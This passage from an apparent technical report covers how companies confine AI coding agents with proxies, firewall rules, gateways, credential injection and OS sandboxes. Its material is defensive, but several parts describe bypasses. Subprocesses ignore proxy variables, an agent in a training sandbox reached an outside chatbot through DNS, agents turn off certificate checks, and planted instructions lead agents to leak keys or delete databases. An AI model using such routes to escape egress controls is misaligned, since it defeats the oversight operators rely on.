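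Managed hooks have the same problem. OpenAI lets administrators require a hook centrally, but Codex doesn't deliver the script, so the customer must distribute and update it separately. Kernel tools can be even harder to maintain. Toyoda and colleagues list harder deployment among the drawbacks of kernel controls, which must run on the same system as the agent. ActPlane, the kernel control they tested, failed to load on two of the three kernel versions.

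This objection is weaker for a company that already manages its developers' computers and can install software on them automatically. Network controls may also need changes on each machine, such as a proxy setting or a trusted certificate. For a company worried mainly about leaks, a shared proxy may still be less work than an endpoint tool. Preventing an agent from deleting local files requires a control on the machine that holds them.

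### Hooks compared with infrastructure

The table compares typical versions of each control, assuming that an administrator manages the network and operating-system controls and the developer can't change them.

| | Hooks | Network controls | Operating-system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tool calls for which the harness runs a hook | Traffic that passes through the proxy or gateway; no local file changes | Files, programs and connections of the processes they cover, including subprocesses |
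| Detail | Tool, arguments and session | Destination and amount of traffic; more with decryption or a gateway | File paths, programs and network addresses; usually no tool or session |
| Setup | Settings and scripts for each harness on every machine | A shared service, plus a way to send each machine's traffic through it | A sandbox or monitoring program on every machine |
| Upkeep | Tests after harness updates; script updates | Allowlists, certificates and keeping the service available | Rules and compatibility with each operating system |
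| Resistance to tampering | Low for a developer's own hooks; better for managed hooks with protected scripts | High if the proxy is on another machine and direct connections can't get out | High against ordinary programs; lower if the developer has administrator rights |
| Effect on the developer | A short wait for each check; refusals can include advice | Failed downloads or connections, often with little explanation | Failed builds or file operations, often with only a permission error |

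A hook can also supply the explanation that a lower-level control lacks. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces its rules in the kernel and writes each match to a file. Hooks then pass the reason from that file to the model.

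## How can network traffic be checked without reconfiguring every tool?

A proxy can refuse only the connections that reach it. A coding agent starts many programs, including Git, package managers and scripts it has just written, and a company can't configure each of them by hand, so it needs a way to route all their traffic through the proxy at once. The available methods differ mainly in what happens when a program ignores proxy settings.

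### Routing traffic to the proxy

The easiest method uses environment variables, which are text settings that programs normally pass on to their subprocesses. Most command-line tools and code libraries look for a proxy's address in `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, and setting these takes no special rights. Codex sets them automatically, according to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026). When a permission profile allows network access, Codex starts a proxy on the developer's machine and adds the variables to every subprocess. The variables can also be set for a single project, as Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project, does. It puts them in a project's local Claude Code settings to send that project's traffic through a small allowlist proxy.

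A program that ignores the proxy variables connects directly, and the proxy has no record of it. In *Politeness vs Enforcement*, Waldrep describes a coding agent on a Linux machine whose operator had set `HTTPS_PROXY`. The agent started a subprocess to renew a login token, but the subprocess didn't inherit the variable and contacted the login service directly. The proxy's dashboards still looked healthy because they counted only traffic that had used the proxy. Waldrep develops a product for this problem and gives few details of the incident, but this kind of bypass is ordinary and can happen without an attacker or a misbehaving model.

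System proxy settings, which an administrator can set for a whole computer, have the same weakness. Browsers and desktop applications usually follow them, but many command-line tools read only the environment variables. Anthropic's *Network proxy* explains that even within one edition of Claude Desktop, different parts use the proxy differently and some traffic bypasses it. An administrator can at least fix the proxy's address in managed configuration.

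A firewall can redirect a program's traffic regardless of the program's own settings. infrashift's *Egress Filtering for AI Agents* describes a setup for development containers in which kernel rules send all connections on the standard web ports, 80 and 443, to a local Squid proxy. Programs that don't support proxies still go through Squid, and allowed requests work normally. Traffic on other ports needs a separate rule. The container also needs extra Linux privileges, `NET_ADMIN` and `NET_RAW`. `NET_ADMIN` permits changes to the firewall, so the protection works only if the agent cannot gain administrator rights inside the container.

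A firewall can also refuse traffic instead of redirecting it. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in restricted environments, runs the agent under its own user account. The kernel rejects any connection from that account that bypasses the proxy, including connections from subprocesses. On a developer's workstation, Waldrep recommends separate accounts for the developer, the agent and the proxy. The proxy needs open internet access, so an agent running under the proxy's account would have it too. The developer's account stays unrestricted, which Waldrep considers essential because people won't run a control that breaks their daily work.

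The strictest method gives the agent a network whose only exit is the proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy cannot connect to outside servers. Linux can do this with a network namespace, which gives a group of processes its own network connections and routes. Containers use the same feature. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a private network between an agent's container and a firewall. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives each job a small virtual machine with no network card, only a channel to programs on the host.

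Isolating the agent like this can also cut it off from the proxy. *Aegis OS* (2026) handles this on Linux with a small relay between the sandbox and the proxy. Each connection carries a random token so that one agent can't use another's permissions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead uses a separate component that processes each sandbox's network packets and forwards only the traffic that the policy allows.

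| Method | What happens to a program that ignores the proxy settings | Rights and setup |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | It connects directly, and the proxy has no record | No special rights, but the variables must reach every process |
| System proxy settings | It connects directly | An administrator can set them for the whole computer |
| Firewall redirection | It reaches the proxy anyway, on the ports the rule covers | Administrator rights on the machine, or extra privileges for the container |
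| Firewall rule for the agent's account | The kernel refuses the connection | Administrator rights and a separate account for the agent |
| Namespace, private network or virtual machine with one exit | The connection fails | Administrator rights or a container system, plus a path to the proxy |

A company can test its setup by using the agent's account to run a program that ignores the proxy settings, then confirming that the program can't connect. *Permission Denied* runs such checks in every sandbox before the agent starts, and also confirms that permitted operations still work.

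### httpjail and Agent Boundaries

Some tools combine a namespace with redirection, so that programs can't bypass the proxy and don't need to support one. An experimental open-source example is *httpjail* from Coder, a company that sells remote development environments. On Linux, httpjail creates a namespace, redirects web traffic to its own proxy and starts the chosen program inside the namespace. The setup requires administrator rights, but the program runs under the developer's normal account.

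Willison, in *httpjail*, tried it with Codex in September 2025, using this command:

```bash
httpjail --js "r.host === 'chatgpt.com'" -- codex
```

The text in quotation marks is a JavaScript rule that allows one host. Codex could reach its model, and attempts to fetch other sites failed at the proxy. Neither Codex nor the project needed any changes. The developer has to type a longer command, though a company could provide a shortcut for it. In Coder's benchmarks, a JavaScript rule added roughly one millisecond of delay per request.

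On a Mac, httpjail provides much less protection. The macOS packet filter can't redirect traffic by user or group, so httpjail only sets environment variables there. Coder calls this "weak mode". As of January 2026, Windows support was still only planned. A company whose developers use different operating systems would therefore get different guarantees from the same tool and rules.

In December 2025 Coder launched Agent Boundaries, a commercial product based on httpjail, for its remote workspaces. It has since renamed the product Agent Firewall. Customers need a paid add-on to use it from version 2.32 of the Coder platform onward, according to Coder's *Agent Firewall*. An administrator writes the rules in a configuration file that every workspace can share. A rule can name a domain, a path and an HTTP method, which is the type of operation a web request makes, such as `GET` to fetch data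 or `POST` to send it.

Agent Firewall offers two kinds of isolation. The default uses namespaces and works with any application, but it needs network-administration rights and, in Docker, a changed security profile or a special runtime. The alternative uses Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts a process without special rights. It runs in ordinary containers but needs Linux 6.7 or later, and tools that don't support proxies stop working. It also can't control UDP, which carries name lookups and some other traffic. Coder rates the Landlock version's resistance to bypass as medium and the default's as strong.

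*Your Agents Need Boundaries* (Jiang, 2025) promises that developers will notice no friction as long as the agent behaves normally, but it gives no measurements. According to Coder's documentation, however, even a harmless tool fails under Landlock if it lacks proxy support. Under the default isolation, a normal task may still need a site that isn't on the allowlist.

### Pipelock's separation of secrets and network access

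Coder's tools check whether a request may go to a particular destination. Pipelock, an open-source proxy that Waldrep develops, also searches the request for secrets. It is designed for a setup in which the agent holds passwords and keys but can reach the network only through the proxy, which has none of the agent's secrets. Any key the agent tries to send out must therefore pass through Pipelock's search.

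According to Pipelock's documentation, the scanner has 65 patterns for items such as API keys and financial account numbers. It also searches incoming pages for text that looks like prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* reports that the product fails closed, blocking a request if scanning times out or the content is too large or unreadable. This protects secrets but occasionally stops legitimate work.

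Help Net Security notes that the separation depends on deployment-level controls such as namespaces, firewall rules or container networks. Pipelock can create a namespace itself on Linux, but some containers don't permit this, and its "best-effort" mode then sends traffic through the proxy without kernel enforcement. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, Waldrep advises putting the agent and the proxy in separate pods. Containers in the same pod share a network, so a network rule can't allow access for one and block the other.

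Pipelock advertises "zero code changes" for its ordinary proxy mode, which is accurate for routing. But most web traffic is encrypted, and scanning its contents requires turning on Pipelock's optional decryption and trusting a new certificate. In *What is an agent firewall?*, Pipelock's developer, LPW, acknowledges that new kinds of credentials and encrypted data will get past its pattern matching. LPW argues that most real leaks involve well-known key formats, which seems plausible for accidents but less so for a determined attacker.

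### Moving name lookups into the proxy

Before a program connects to a site such as `pypi.org`, it normally sends the name to a DNS server, which replies with the numerical address. This lookup can leak data even if the program never connects, because the requested name can contain arbitrary text and travels to a server controlled by the domain's owner. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a research agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot by sending its traffic through DNS, which the network filter didn't cover.

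Several designs therefore remove name lookup from the agent's environment and leave it to the proxy. Ghosh's proxy doesn't look up a name outside the allowlist until a person approves the connection. Pipelock searches the address for secrets before looking it up. On Linux, httpjail answers every lookup with the dummy address `6.6.6.6`, then redirects the resulting connection to its proxy, which gets the site's name from the request. The earlier version of httpjail that Willison described let all DNS traffic through by default.

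A proxy that looks up domain names itself can also check which addresses they point to. Cloud machines often have an internal service that hands out temporary credentials, and a permitted name might point to it. Ghosh's proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a system for running coding benchmarks, rejects any allowed name that points to an internal address. It then connects to the exact address it checked, because a second lookup could return a different one.

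Removing DNS breaks some programs because they try to look up a site themselves before they contact the proxy. Agent Firewall has an option that restores real DNS for such cases, but Coder warns that it also restores the leak.

### The proxy-only container

*How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (simedw, who works at the AI company V7, June 2026) describes a production system that combines these measures. The system runs agents in containers on a server, not on developers' laptops.

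simedw first tried two weaker approaches. Environment variables worked only for programs that used them. A Docker internal network removed the normal route to the internet, but the agent could still reach a DNS service, other ports on the proxy container and possibly some services on the host. simedw therefore gives each agent run its own network bridge, a virtual switch that connects the container to the host, and attaches firewall rules to that bridge.

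The rules permit connections only to the proxy's address and port. They drop UDP traffic, including DNS, and limit how quickly the container can open new connections. Another rule prevents the container from reaching any other service on the host. The proxy variables remain in the container so that tools can find the proxy, but the security doesn't depend on them. This assumes that the agent lacks permission to change the host's network or firewall.

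Each run receives a short-lived token that identifies the customer and the domains and models the run may use. When a program requests a connection, the proxy checks the token, compares the site with the allowlist, looks up the site's address and rejects the connection if that address is internal. It also replaces placeholder keys with real ones. Many gateways use this technique, called credential injection.

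simedw's list of operational problems is useful because product announcements rarely include one. Claude Code contacts two addresses at startup and can hang if a reply doesn't have the expected form, so the proxy returns an immediate "not found" error. If a model's streamed answer breaks off, the client software may wait forever unless the proxy adds an error message. When a remote server disappears without closing its connection, Linux takes about two hours to notice by default, so simedw shortened the time limit to a few seconds. A developer who ran into any of these would see only a coding agent that had stopped responding.

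### What a proxy can read in an encrypted request

When a tool uses a proxy to reach an encrypted site, it first sends a request such as `CONNECT pypi.org:443`. The proxy opens a connection to the site and passes encrypted data in both directions. If a firewall redirects the traffic, there is no `CONNECT` request, but the tool's first encrypted-connection message normally contains the site's name in readable form. Ghosh's proxy and the one in *Who Grades the Agent?* compare the name in the `CONNECT` request with the name in that first message and refuse the connection if they differ, which stops a permitted name from hiding another destination.

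Many designs check only the hostname. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox proxy allows or blocks traffic based on the requested host and doesn't decrypt anything. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) takes the same approach for a research sandbox. It describes this control as shallower than rules about methods and paths, but the proxy never handles decrypted content and programs don't have to trust a new certificate.

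TLS interception lets a proxy check the method, full path and contents of an encrypted request. The proxy completes the encrypted connection itself, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. McCanna used this approach to examine Claude Code in *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*. The decrypted traffic included prompts to Anthropic's model, usage data for the monitoring company Datadog and connections to MCP servers at startup.

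To impersonate `pypi.org`, the proxy must present a certificate in that site's name. It creates one and signs it with the key of its own certificate authority. A tool accepts this certificate only if it trusts that authority.

### Why interception brings friction back

Installing the new certificate authority once per computer may not be enough, because programming languages and tools often keep their own lists of trusted certificates. httpjail and simedw's container set several environment variables so that the common ones trust the authority, but some programs need further steps.

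| Program | Where to add the proxy's certificate authority |
|---|---|
| OpenSSL and many command-line tools | `SSL_CERT_FILE` |
| curl | `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` |
| Python's Requests library | `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` |
| Node.js | `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` |
| Git | `GIT_SSL_CAINFO` |
| Cargo, the Rust package manager | `CARGO_HTTP_CAINFO` |
| gRPC, a library for calls between services | `GRPC_DEFAULT_SSL_ROOTS_FILE_PATH` |
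| Go programs on macOS | The system keychain |

Anthropic states that Claude Code trusts both its bundled certificates and the operating system's list, so many company proxies work without further setup. But a copy installed through npm, the JavaScript package manager, can't read the system list on versions of Node.js before 22.15. That may explain why Claude Code fails in a support article from the network-security vendor Cato Networks, even though the company's certificate is in the system list. Setting `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` fixes the problem. Codex uses a separate variable, `CODEX_CA_CERTIFICATE`, which the consultancy Inventive HQ advises setting before logging in.

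These failures can be hard to diagnose because part of a product may still work. Craft explains that the browser pane in its agent application loads pages normally behind an intercepting proxy because the browser uses the system's certificates. The agent's own requests run on Node.js and fail with the message "fetch failed", which doesn't mention certificates.

A coding agent may also respond to such an error by turning off certificate checks, which simedw warns is a tempting fix that agents readily find. That may not defeat the sandbox, but the setting can end up in the code the agent writes, and the software would then accept forged certificates in production.

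Some programs accept only a particular certificate or key for a site, a practice called certificate pinning. Adding the proxy's authority to every trust list doesn't make these programs accept its certificates. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes strict pinning as incompatible with interception, so a company has to exempt the site, replace the program or stop using it.

Decrypting traffic for only a few sites reduces these problems. Ghosh's proxy decrypts traffic for sites that need a secret from the host and, by default, checks only the name on other encrypted connections. Its certificate authority is valid only for the chosen sites, so a stolen signing key would be much less useful than one valid for any site. A company might decrypt only the traffic to its code-hosting service, where the path matters most.

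### Installing a package under an allowlist

For example, the agent runs `pip install` for an image-processing library in a container like simedw's. The allowlist contains `pypi.org`, which holds the package index, and `files.pythonhosted.org`, which holds the package files. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic to either site.

1. The package manager, pip, reads `HTTPS_PROXY` and sends the proxy the request `CONNECT pypi.org:443`. It doesn't look up the name itself.
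2. The proxy finds `pypi.org` on the allowlist, looks up its address, confirms that the address is public and opens the connection.
3. pip verifies the real site's certificate and downloads the list of available versions. The proxy's log contains the site's name but not the package's.
4. The list directs pip to `files.pythonhosted.org`, so pip makes another `CONNECT` request, which the proxy also allows.
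5. The package's build script tries to download a compiled component from `downloads.example.com`. That site isn't on the allowlist, so the proxy refuses the request without looking up the name.

The installation fails at the last step, even though the request was reasonable and both package sites were available. Without access to `files.pythonhosted.org`, it would fail earlier, because pip could find the package but not download it. httpjail's sample rule for package registries includes `pypi.org` but not `files.pythonhosted.org`, so Python package installations would probably fail this way.

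The error message depends on how the refusal happens. Without decryption, the proxy rejects the `CONNECT` request with status 403, and Python tools typically report "Tunnel connection failed: 403 Forbidden". Many tools discard any explanation that comes with it. If httpjail has decrypted the request, it can return a normal web response that names the blocked address:

```text
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
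Content-Type: text/plain

httpjail: Blocked GET https://downloads.example.com/component.so
```

A build script that ignored the proxy variables would produce a more confusing error. The container has no DNS, so the script would probably report that the site doesn't exist. If a firewall silently drops a connection, the program may wait until it times out. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes model-training sandboxes that return a 403 response with a reason so that tools fail at once.

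An administrator can find the blocked site in the proxy's log and decide whether to add it. Ghosh's system instead holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person on the host approves or refuses it. That avoids a failed build if somebody is watching, but it brings back the interruptions that wear people out. The sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* also have an audit mode, which logs what a policy would refuse without blocking anything. A company could use such a mode for a few weeks to find missing sites before it starts enforcing the list.

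Broader lists reduce these failures. *Permission Denied* uses a list of 205 domains, adapted from the defaults for Claude Code's web version. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes another option, which is to send package requests to an internal copy of the registry. Developers run the same command, and the company can choose which packages and versions are available.

### What a domain allowlist can't tell apart

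In the pip example, the proxy would have treated an upload to `pypi.org` the same way as the download. A control that has only the IP address has even less information. *AgentBouncer* points out that at the system-call level, installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as a connection to some address on port 443.

Shared sites such as `github.com` make this a serious gap. *Aegis OS* gives the example of GitHub's API, where an agent with a valid token could use the same permitted address to read an issue or to publish private code. Wildcards widen the gap. Docker warns that its default entry `*.googleapis.com` covers many services besides the AI services it is meant to allow.

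Some permitted sites fetch material from elsewhere on request. One is the public proxy for Go modules, which supplies packages to Go programs. Ghosh notes that it could pass data from the workspace to other servers. It can also let in material that the operator meant to keep out. In some coding tasks in *Avalon-M1*, the Go proxy had later versions of the repository that the agent was supposed to fix, and those could contain the solution.

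An allowlist also doesn't check what an allowed domain sends back. Jiang lists supply-chain attacks among the threats that Agent Boundaries addresses, and it can block an unknown registry. But stopping a malicious package on an approved registry requires checking the package itself.

More detailed rules close part of the gap. OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent sandbox, has a separate allowlist for each program, so pip can reach `pypi.org` but not GitHub's API, while Claude Code can reach GitHub but not `pypi.org`. This helps when one program might misuse a site that another program needs. A company that decrypts traffic can also allow `GET` requests to a registry and refuse `POST`, or permit only the paths of its own repositories. Someone has to write and maintain these rules, which can still be too broad. Even a `GET` request can carry data out in its address and headers.

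httpjail can also cap the total size of a request. Coder intends this mainly to stop agents from leaking source code, and a limit of one kilobyte would block most source files. An API key would still fit.

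## What do gateways for model and tool traffic add?

An allowlist that permits `api.anthropic.com` lets every prompt through, along with any source code or passwords in it. A company could decrypt that traffic at its proxy, but it doesn't need to if the harness sends its requests to a model gateway instead of directly to the provider. The gateway uses a certificate for its own address, so it doesn't have to impersonate the provider.

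### A prompt's route through a model gateway

According to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway*, each developer has a key for the gateway, and the gateway has a key for the company's account with the model provider. A developer can connect Claude Code manually by setting the environment variables `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the gateway's address and `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN` to the developer's key.

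A prompt then takes this route:

1. Claude Code sends the request to the company's address with the developer's key.
2. The gateway identifies the developer and checks the company's rules on models and budgets.
3. Depending on the product, it searches the prompt for sensitive data, blocks or redacts what it finds, and records the request.
4. It forwards the request to the provider with the company's key.
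5. The reply returns through the gateway in small pieces as the model produces it.

The provider's key never reaches a developer's machine, and when someone leaves, the company revokes one gateway key.

In mid-2026 Anthropic released its own version, the Claude apps gateway, which developers sign in to with their work accounts. It is included in the `claude` program and runs as one container with a database, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud*. Amazon announced a version for AWS a week later, according to InfoQ's *AWS Ships Claude Apps Gateway as Self-Hosted Control Plane for Claude Code* (2026).

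### Which harnesses accept a gateway

Most major harnesses have a setting for the gateway's address, but it doesn't always produce a direct connection.

| Harness | Setting | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` | A few requests still go directly to Anthropic |
| Codex | `openai_base_url` | Tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud don't use the local setting |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | `COPILOT_PROVIDER_BASE_URL`, plus `COPILOT_MODEL` for the model | It can't send custom headers |
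| Cursor | "Override OpenAI Base URL" | Requests go through Cursor's servers first |

Codex ignores `openai_base_url` in a project's own configuration files, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. This prevents a malicious repository from using the setting to send a developer's prompts and credentials to a stranger's server. Opper, a gateway vendor, lists the two Copilot variables. Some gateways use the missing headers to identify developers, so Cloudflare's *GitHub Copilot CLI* recommends an interface that needs only the standard login header.

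Cursor is the hardest case. LiteLLM, which makes gateway software, warns that newer versions of Cursor don't show the setting on every plan. Where the setting is available, Cursor's servers contact the gateway, so the company has to make the gateway reachable from the internet. The company can't limit access to Cursor's servers by address, because Cursor publishes no fixed addresses for this traffic, according to its reply in the forum thread *Can we get Cursor Server egress IP ranges*. Cursor also receives each prompt before the gateway can redact it. Cursor recommends hooks for security controls and warns that custom gateways can cause delays, rate limits and compatibility problems.

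Developers who can set the gateway's address can also remove it. In Claude Code, an administrator can lock the address through managed settings and, since version 2.1.285, make the gateway the only permitted destination. Codex applies the managed address when it starts, but a developer can change some settings during a session, according to agentgateway's *Microsoft Intune*, a guide to managing these settings on company computers. For Cursor, the guide relies on scripts that periodically check and repair the setting.

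These locks don't apply to other programs on the machine. A company that wants all model traffic to use the gateway also needs a network rule that blocks direct connections to providers. This rule has side effects, such as breaking Claude Code's fast mode. Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly to check whether fast mode is available, so fast mode can fail while ordinary requests still work.

### Inspecting and redacting prompts

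Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI Vibe Coding Platform* is a reference architecture for companies whose employees build software with AI. It sends prompts through Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which searches them for sensitive data and can block them before they reach a provider. Cloudflare is concerned that employees may include such data by accident, but a coding agent can also send it without the developer typing anything sensitive. If the agent opens a configuration file that contains a password, the harness includes the password in its next request to the model. The gateway can keep the password from the provider, but the agent's process has already read it.

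Blocking a request is simpler than redacting it. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* advises operators to inspect requests without modifying them, because some features depend on a header and a matching field in the request body. If the gateway removes one and leaves the other, the provider may reject the request.

With recent Claude models, the harness returns the model's earlier reasoning with each new request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each block of reasoning is valid only if everything before it stays the same. If a gateway starts redacting a password that the model has already received, the earlier messages no longer match and the request can fail. A gateway that makes the same replacement from the start should avoid this, since the provider always receives the same text. When a secret has to be removed later, Anthropic advises also deleting all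 the reasoning that follows it, so the model has to continue without that reasoning.

Inspection also produces false alarms. Claude Code's prompts contain source code and XML-style tags, which a web firewall can mistake for an attack. Anthropic warns that such a firewall may pass short test messages but reject real sessions, so an administrator should test a gateway with an actual coding task before a rollout.

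A gateway can also inspect the model's replies, and in principle it could stop a dangerous tool call before the harness receives it. However, Claude Code stalls if the gateway holds each reply until it is complete, and it abandons a reply if no data arrives for too long. The gateway also has to pass on small keep-alive messages, which may be the only data sent during long pauses for reasoning. To check a whole tool call, the gateway would have to hold back at least that part of the reply, which makes the developer wait. A hook can do the same check more easily because the harness already pauses for it.

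### What the gateway records

A plain proxy can log that a laptop contacted Anthropic, while a gateway can also log which developer made the request, which model they used and what the prompt contained. Claude Code labels each request with a session number and, where relevant, the sub-agent that sent it.

Since version 2.1.273, it can add headers that describe the agent's work. One header lists the tools that just ran and how long each took in milliseconds, such as `Bash=742;Read=9`. Another, added slightly later, groups the requests that serve one prompt. The headers contain no prompt text or file contents, so a company could measure tool use without storing what developers write. For most gateways, an administrator has to turn the headers on.

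None of this would reveal the log upload from the test script, because that upload doesn't pass through the gateway.

The records are also weak evidence of which program made a request, and couldn't be used to prove that one came from Claude Code. Anthropic notes that a sign-in token for its gateway identifies the developer who approved the sign-in, not the program using the token, and any program can fill in the other fields.

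### Risks of a shared gateway

A gateway adds an extra stop to each request, and inspection adds more time. Cursor warns about the delay but gives no measurements, so a company would have to test its own setup. A gateway can also raise the price of each request. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and Claude Code marks the parts of a request that they can reuse. If the gateway removes those marks, requests still work, but the company pays full price for the whole conversation on every turn.

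New versions of Claude Code add headers and fields, so a gateway that forwards only the ones it recognises will break new features. Anthropic says its own gateway avoids this because the company builds and tests it with each release. Customers who use another gateway have to keep it up to date.

If a shared gateway fails, every developer who depends on it can lose access to the model. If a signed-in developer opens Claude Code and Anthropic's gateway is unreachable, the program exits after about ten seconds instead of starting without their company's managed settings. The gateway can switch to another model provider during an outage, but that doesn't help if the gateway itself is down. Automated build jobs can't use Anthropic's gateway because a person has to approve the sign-in through a browser. Anthropic tells customers to connect those jobs directly to the provider, so they need their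 own credentials and controls.

Prompt logs raise a privacy problem because they create another copy of the company's source code and any secrets in the prompts, and they let an employer read what developers wrote to the agent. Anthropic's gateway doesn't store prompts or replies. By default, it reports the developer's identity, the model, the number of tokens and the latency. A company can also choose to collect logs that may include commands and file paths. Cloudflare's architecture includes prompt logging, and Cloudflare hosts the gateway, so an outside company handles the prompts.

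A gateway is also an attractive target because it holds the provider's key. Anthropic's gateway can send settings to developers' machines, including hooks that run shell commands, so an attacker who controlled it could potentially run code on every connected machine. Claude Code therefore normally refuses to sign in to a gateway with a public internet address.

### Tool gateways and local MCP servers

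A tool gateway does a similar job for MCP servers, checking each call against the company's rules before forwarding or refusing it. Cloudflare's version, MCP server portals, records tool calls and controls which tools people may use. Tool gateways help with the shared-domain problem of network allowlists because reading a GitHub issue and deleting a repository are separate tool calls, so the gateway can allow the first and refuse the second.

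This works for remote MCP servers, which the harness contacts over the network. But many MCP servers are local programs that the harness starts as subprocesses and exchanges messages with through standard input and output. These messages never reach the network, so a tool gateway doesn't receive them.

A company can replace a local server with a remote one, or change the harness's configuration so that calls to the local server go through the gateway. The strictest gateway design that Toyoda and colleagues tested changes the configuration. Managed settings also have to prevent developers from adding other servers. In Claude Code, an administrator can allow only the MCP servers on a managed list. Anthropic warns that if the administrator turns on this restriction without supplying a list, Claude Code still permits every server that the company hasn't specifically denied.

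Rerouting covers the calls to a local server but not what the server does next, such as opening files or making its own connections. The agent may also be able to do the same job without MCP. For example, if the gateway blocks a call to delete a remote branch, an agent with access to the developer's Git credentials can still delete it with `git push`.

In Cloudflare's architecture, protection depends heavily on where the agent runs. In the browser-based version, generated code runs in Cloudflare's containers or in a lighter isolated environment, and Cloudflare controls all outgoing traffic. In the version for local harnesses, the code runs on the developer's machine until the developer uploads it. A company can still send model traffic and MCP calls through Cloudflare's gateways, but ordinary shell commands on that machine bypass them.

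### Credential injection with iron-proxy

A gateway can block an action more reliably if the agent doesn't have the key it would need to perform that action without going through the gateway. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) describes how agentgateway, an open-source gateway, keeps keys for MCP servers and other services away from the agent and adds them to outgoing requests.

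iron-proxy, another open-source program, shows how this works for ordinary web requests. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* explains its use with Hermes, the company's own agent, which can run commands inside a Docker container. Without the proxy, the container normally holds real API keys, and an agent that follows planted instructions could read them and send them away.

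Suppose a program in the container needs OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models.

1. During setup, Hermes creates a random placeholder for the OpenRouter key. The real key stays on the host computer.
2. Hermes starts the container with the placeholder in `OPENROUTER_API_KEY`, the variable where programs normally look for the key. It also sets the proxy variables and makes the proxy's certificate available.
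3. The program sends a request to `openrouter.ai` with the placeholder in the login header.
4. iron-proxy checks the destination. If the site isn't on the allowlist, it returns a 403 error. It also refuses internal addresses, even if a permitted name points to one.
5. It decrypts the request through TLS interception and replaces the placeholder with the real key.
6. It encrypts the request again, sends it to OpenRouter and records it.

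The login header changes like this:

```text
From the container:  Authorization: Bearer hermes-proxy-openrouter-...
To OpenRouter:       Authorization: Bearer <the real key>
```

The placeholder lets existing software work without changes. Infisical, which makes a similar product, notes that some programs won't send a request unless they find a credential first. A stolen placeholder is useless outside the proxy, but Nous Research warns that this protection fails if an attacker steals the proxy's signing key or redirects its traffic.

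By default, Hermes does not start the container if iron-proxy is enabled but not running. An administrator can change this, but then the container starts with the real keys inside whenever the proxy is unavailable. The default allowlist contains only model providers, so `pip install` would need extra entries to work through the proxy.

Replacing a placeholder with the real credential doesn't work for some logins. A program that calls Amazon's cloud services must sign each request with its secret key. A signature made with a placeholder would be wrong, and swapping text in a header can't correct it. Nous Research lists these logins as uncovered, along with Google logins that use a service-account file. If a developer has passed such credentials into the container, the agent still has the real ones, and Hermes displays a warning but starts anyway.

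Hermes directs traffic to iron-proxy with environment variables, which some programs ignore. Those programs would have only placeholders for the keys that iron-proxy covers, but they could send other data out unless the proxy is the container's only route to the network.

fnox's *Credential proxy* describes a tool developers can start on their own machines with `fnox proxy run -- claude`. The tool's rules specify where each secret may go, but it doesn't prevent other access by the same user, so an agent might still find a key in the developer's files. Permit.io's *Credentials & Connections* describes a gateway that also removes secrets from the responses it returns to the agent. The gateway stores credentials in plain text unless an administrator turns on its encrypted vault.

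### Thakker's objections

Credential injection makes a key hard to steal, but an agent can still use the key for harmful requests. In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, supports proxies that inject credentials but warns that one that adds them to every request is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If an agent follows a planted instruction to delete a database, the proxy supplies the key.

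The PocketOS deletion shows why hiding a token from an agent isn't enough. If a proxy had held the company's broad access token and added it to any request for that cloud service, the agent could still have deleted the database without seeing the token. A token without permission to delete databases would have prevented the deletion.

Thakker's second objection is that if several agents share one key behind the proxy, the outside service's logs don't show which agent sent each request. Hermes has this problem because its containers use the same real key for a given provider. The proxy's own log may help, since it records which container sent a refused request.

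He also warns against keeping the secret store on the same host as the agent, because that only moves the secret. iron-proxy runs on the same computer as the container, so its protection depends on the agent staying inside the container. Another mistake is to forward the caller's own token from one service to the next, because an attacker could steal it at any of those services.

Thakker would give each agent its own identity, only the permissions its job requires and a list of permitted destinations. The proxy would verify the agent's identity, obtain a short-lived credential for that one call and add it to the request. If the agent works for a particular developer, the request would also include the developer's identity. The agent could then do only what both it and the developer are allowed to do, and the logs would record both identities.

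He also recommends separate permissions for proposing a change to infrastructure and applying it. An agent could prepare the change, but the change would go through the same review as a human's work before taking effect. This separation matters for spending as well as security. In a recent incident Thakker describes, agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in roughly 36 hours. A budget at the model gateway would not have capped that bill directly, because it limits spending on the model, not on the machines the agents rent.

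## How does the operating system confine an agent on the developer's own machine?

The operating system can stop an agent from reading or deleting local files, which gateways and proxies can't do. Claude Code and Codex both have sandboxes that rely on the operating system for this. The harness starts a command with fewer permissions than the developer has, and the kernel blocks any action they don't allow.

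### How a command's limits reach its subprocesses

In Zhong and colleagues' `cargo build` example, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts Cargo, and Cargo starts a dependency's build script. If the harness puts the shell in a sandbox, Cargo and the build script inherit its limits and can't remove them. The harness doesn't have to detect the build script to confine it. The same applies to Git, package managers and test runners, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

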